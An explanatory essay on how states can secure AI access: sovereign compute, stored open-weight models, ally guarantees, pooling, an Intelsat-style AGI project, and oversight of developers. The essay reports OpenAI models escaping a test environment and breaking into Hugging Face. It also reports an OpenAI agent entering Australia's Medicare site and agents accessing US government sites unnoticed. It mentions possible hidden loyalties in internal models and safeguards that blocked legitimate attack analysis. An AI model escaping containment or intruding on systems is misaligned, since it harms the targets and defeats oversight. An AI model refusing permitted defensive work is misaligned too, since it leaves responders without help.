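CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it, explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. Its index listed 185 such projects in August 2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published the same week, counts 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023.

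The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. These totals combine announced spending with money that governments have already spent, so they are a poor guide to what would be running if a crisis came soon.

More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies still depends on American technology at a different layer.

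But the layer matters in a crisis. A country that rents a model loses it as soon as the supplier stops serving it, while one that owns Nvidia chips can keep using them for years after exports stop, although it cannot easily replace them or buy more. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud is somewhere in between. Its 4,000 or more Nvidia chips are in the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud. If the US government ordered Oracle to stop, the chips would remain, but Abu Dhabi would need people who could run them without Oracle.

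### Training a model and running one

Woodward and Rogoyski think that training frontier models is out of reach for nearly every dependent state, but that many could afford to run capable models domestically. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| What a state pays for | Cost | What it would still depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 100,000-chip cluster for frontier training | $3–5 billion, with further spending that grows each year | Imported chips and very scarce researchers |
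| Data centres to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Somebody else releasing or licensing a good model |
| An open-weight model adapted to national needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The original developer's next release |
| People to test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Keeping those people in the country |

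Britain has mostly chosen the cheaper options. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for running Kimi K3, even though it is one of the cheaper options. The cluster prices above imply $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A government with $50 million could buy 15 to 26 such sets, although a small buyer might pay more per chip.

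Some governments are training weaker models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Translation is one narrow task, but governments need it in an emergency.

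*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Vance-Law and Bligen, 2026), published by the Decentralization Research Center in October, makes a similar point more broadly. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and finds working alternatives at every layer except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. The center favours decentralization, and the builders of three of the projects wrote their own case studies. Systems that work well in ordinary times may also not have been tested in a crisis.

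### Open-weight models as a reserve

A government that has chips also needs a model that nobody can take away. The cheapest way to get one is to download an open-weight model and keep it. Kimi K3's parameters fit on a single large storage drive. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store such models themselves, because a service that hosts open-weight models can shut down as suddenly as one that provides a closed model. They also recommend regularly practising the switch to the stored models.

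An incident in July 2026 shows why a reserve can be useful even if no government cuts anyone off. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, but safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like launching one. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, the staff then turned to a streamlined version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which gave them valuable information. This is only one case, and developers could fix the problem by approving investigators in advance. But a hospital under attack could run into the same problem with less time and fewer experts than Hugging Face had.

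The US government reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models that month. A ban could have made such a reserve harder to build. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 companies to sign the July 24 statement sold access to a closed frontier model. Accounts conflict on what the closed developers wanted. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. But according to Forlini, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing". Anthropic's chief executive also opposed a ban.

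Two days before the companies' statement, the Little Tech Association sent the government a letter on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. The association accepted that government and critical infrastructure might need stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country operates remotely, but not for published models that people run on their own machines. A downloaded model could still contain a hidden flaw, so a government should test it before relying on it.

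Woodward and Rogoyski worry that the United States could start deciding which foreign open-weight models its allies may use. An ally's main supply and its fallback would then both depend on the same government. A country that had already stored a model would still have it, though it might face pressure not to use it. Since storage costs little, it makes sense to download good models before anyone restricts them, and to replace them as better ones come out.

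### Guarantees between allies

A reserve does not give a country the best models, so its government may also want a promise of continued access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate assurances like those countries already use for energy and defence supplies. A producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before imposing restrictions, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski also want developers to keep serving allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders when everyone else loses access.

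A list of approved foreign users drawn up in advance would have made a narrower cut-off possible in June 2026. Such a list would have to include small waterworks and hospitals as well as national agencies, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

Such an agreement costs little money but may require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. The promise is also least reliable when the producer state is itself in danger, as the history of GPS suggests. A licensed copy of a closed model in the ally's own data centre would be much more reliable, but the developer would have to trust the ally to protect it from theft.

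Dependent states have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes lithography machines for chip production, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But withholding lithography machines would take months to affect anyone's supply of AI, so the threat is more useful for negotiating a guarantee than for enforcing one during a cyberattack.

### Sharing machines with neighbours

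Small countries can also pool their hardware. Suppose five countries each own 200 chips and normally use half of them. If one has an emergency, it can use its own 200 and the 400 its neighbours are not using, so it has three times what it owns. Pooling therefore helps when one member is attacked, but it adds nothing when all five need their full capacity at once, as they might in a global pandemic.

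Shared computing pools can start small. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for computing that African universities will share. The project aims to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third, according to CNAS's project list. The European Union plans much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, less than a fifth as many as the Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee.

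Some people want countries to go further and build frontier AI together. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European states share particle accelerators that none of them would have built alone. CERN publishes its research, so a similar AI project might give every member a model to keep. But the project could not safely publish a model with very dangerous capabilities. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that AGI, unlike CERN's discoveries, will probably be used mainly for commercial purposes.

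### An Intelsat for AI

Intelsat was an international organization that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

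Intelsat's satellites reached every continent by 1969. Its founders had agreed to renegotiate their terms, and from 1973 new rules capped the American vote at 40%. This is encouraging for allies who fear that a bad first deal on AI would be permanent. However, satellites could not help the United States escape the Intelsat agreement, while frontier AI might help it escape an agreement on AI.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition and then bargain together with the United States. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier AI training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop the AI.

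Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

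If all eight other founders sided with the United States, together they would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds threshold. But the exact rules matter a lot. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only the countries' shares, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 68%, and would meet the threshold alone. Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain it.

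Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would be in good standing. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use that AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. The governing board would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. A dependent state in good standing would therefore gain some money and a better promise, but would still be using a service that others control.

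The safeguards against American control could also cause trouble in a crisis. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If any one of them could act alone, and each had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 9% (1 − 0.99⁹). The founders would also divide the encrypted parameters among themselves, and six would have to cooperate to unlock them. If a war destroyed four founding governments, the remaining five might be unable to use the model.

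MacAskill calls the project tentatively desirable but expects many of the details to be wrong. He accepts that it could be bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. It would need years of negotiation, so it would help decide who controls future AI much more than it would help prepare for a cyberattack next year.

### Checks on those who hold the models

A country may keep its access and still suffer if a developer hides an accident or a leader uses the models to take power. On September 29, 2026, the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, give staff the authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, hire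 an independent auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

Trump called the tech firms' accord to police their own AI development "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord leaves open whether to turn its steps into law later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose penalties. Other countries, including those in the Global South, had no part in the decision.

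In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Requiring companies to notify affected governments within days would take companies little effort and would help defenders much more than a report to the company's own board.

Outsiders can also find problems that a company has missed. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed two US government websites without the company noticing. Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's did at Anthropic, can see much more, but the company may remove evidence from what they publish. These evaluators can warn the developer about a dangerous model, but they can do much less for a foreign government if they are not allowed to tell it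 what they found. They also need access to the models a company uses internally, since one of those models could have a secret loyalty.

The accord is mainly about models that misbehave, not about coups. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with them, and governments to avoid depending on one organization for most of their military AI. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic already tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and not every specialised one, and Anthropic can change the rule.

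Emergencies make these rules hard to apply. A government may have good reasons to impose a curfew or postpone an election after an earthquake, and a model cannot always determine whether the government is acting lawfully. A rule based on procedure would be easier to check. For example, emergency uses of military and police AI could require approval from a court or legislature, which could expire after 30 days. This would slow the response a little, but it would make it harder for a leader to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

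### Counting what is left after accidents

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preserving the capacity to recover instead of on better AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson argues that a country should judge its AI strategy by the benefits that remain after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gets advanced AI later could overtake the leader if it handles these problems better.

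Jackson's example is a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the leader's. The illustrative figures below assume that AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and that the runner-up starts two years late.

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | After 162 years |
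| $50 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion | After 42 years |
| $95 billion | $5 billion | $9.75 billion | After about 4 years |
| $103 billion | −$3 billion | $2.15 billion | At once, since the leader loses money from the start |

So a small advantage in resilience changes who comes out ahead only if accidents cancel out nearly all of AI's benefits. Nobody knows whether they will. Jackson thinks the incidents seen so far have done fairly little damage, which is closer to the first row. The example also assumes that the runner-up is not harmed by accidents until it starts using advanced AI, but Jackson accepts that serious accidents would spread across borders.

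Resilience can be worth paying for even if it doesn't change who is ahead. In the first row, cutting costs by 5% saves $1 billion a year, so any measure that achieves this for less is a good investment. A dependent state can also take many of these measures without anyone's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski think that spending on the basic security of critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training a model.

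### One country under attack

In this invented example, a country of 15 million people gets all its frontier AI from abroad. Attackers break into 2,000 organizations, including hospitals, banks and an electricity company. They seem to be using a leading American model, so the US government suspends foreign access to it that day. The suspension lasts 19 days, as long as the suspension of Fable 5 in 2026.

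| What the country arranged beforehand | First day | First month | First year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Staff work without the model | Access returns on day 19 | It faces the same risk again |
| Backups, patched systems and practised staff | Fewer organizations fail, and some switch to manual work | Staff restore systems from clean copies | Old flaws cause fewer repeat attacks |
| A stored open-weight model but no chips | No help | Some help if it can rent or borrow chips | A model to use once it has bought chips |
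| A stored model and chips to run it | Help with sorting alerts and checking code, within hours | Steady help, but weaker on unfamiliar flaws | A version adapted to local systems |
| An access guarantee with a list of approved users | The best model for those on the list, if the ally keeps its word | Others wait for the suspension to end | A claim for compensation if the ally broke its word |
| A regional pool | Extra chips, if the network works | More capacity, unless neighbours are also under attack | Shared costs of replacing equipment |
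| A seat in an international project | Probably nothing, since members need time to vote | Access if the members agree | Some say in who gets the next model |
| Checks on developers | An early warning, if the developer must report misuse | Details of how the attackers used the model | Evidence for courts, and limits on emergency powers |

Suppose the country owns ten sets of 64 chips, which cost $20 million to $30 million, and each set can help 50 organizations at a time. If every organization needs 20 hours of the model's time, the country can serve all 2,000 in 80 hours, or a little over three days. If the chips are split equally between two sites and the attack cuts the power to one, serving them all takes nearly a week. If all the chips are at the site that loses power, the country can't use any of them until it returns. Splitting the chips between sites may therefore matter more on the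 first day than buying a few more.

The stored model and the guarantee work well together because they fail for different reasons. The guarantee gives responders a better model for the flaws that the stored one cannot fix, and they can still use the stored model if the ally breaks its promise.

The rest of the year is harder to plan for. Suppose engineers discover that they can't make the electricity company's old control system safe and need a new design. Foreign access has returned by then, so they can use the best models again, and they have time to try several designs. They most need people who know how the old system worked and a regulator who will let them test alternatives. If the suspension had been part of a long war, they would have to do the same work with the stored model.

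The country would probably not leave $20 million of chips idle between attacks. Its hospitals and ministries would use them every day and would want to keep using them in an emergency, so somebody has to decide in advance who gives up their share during an attack.
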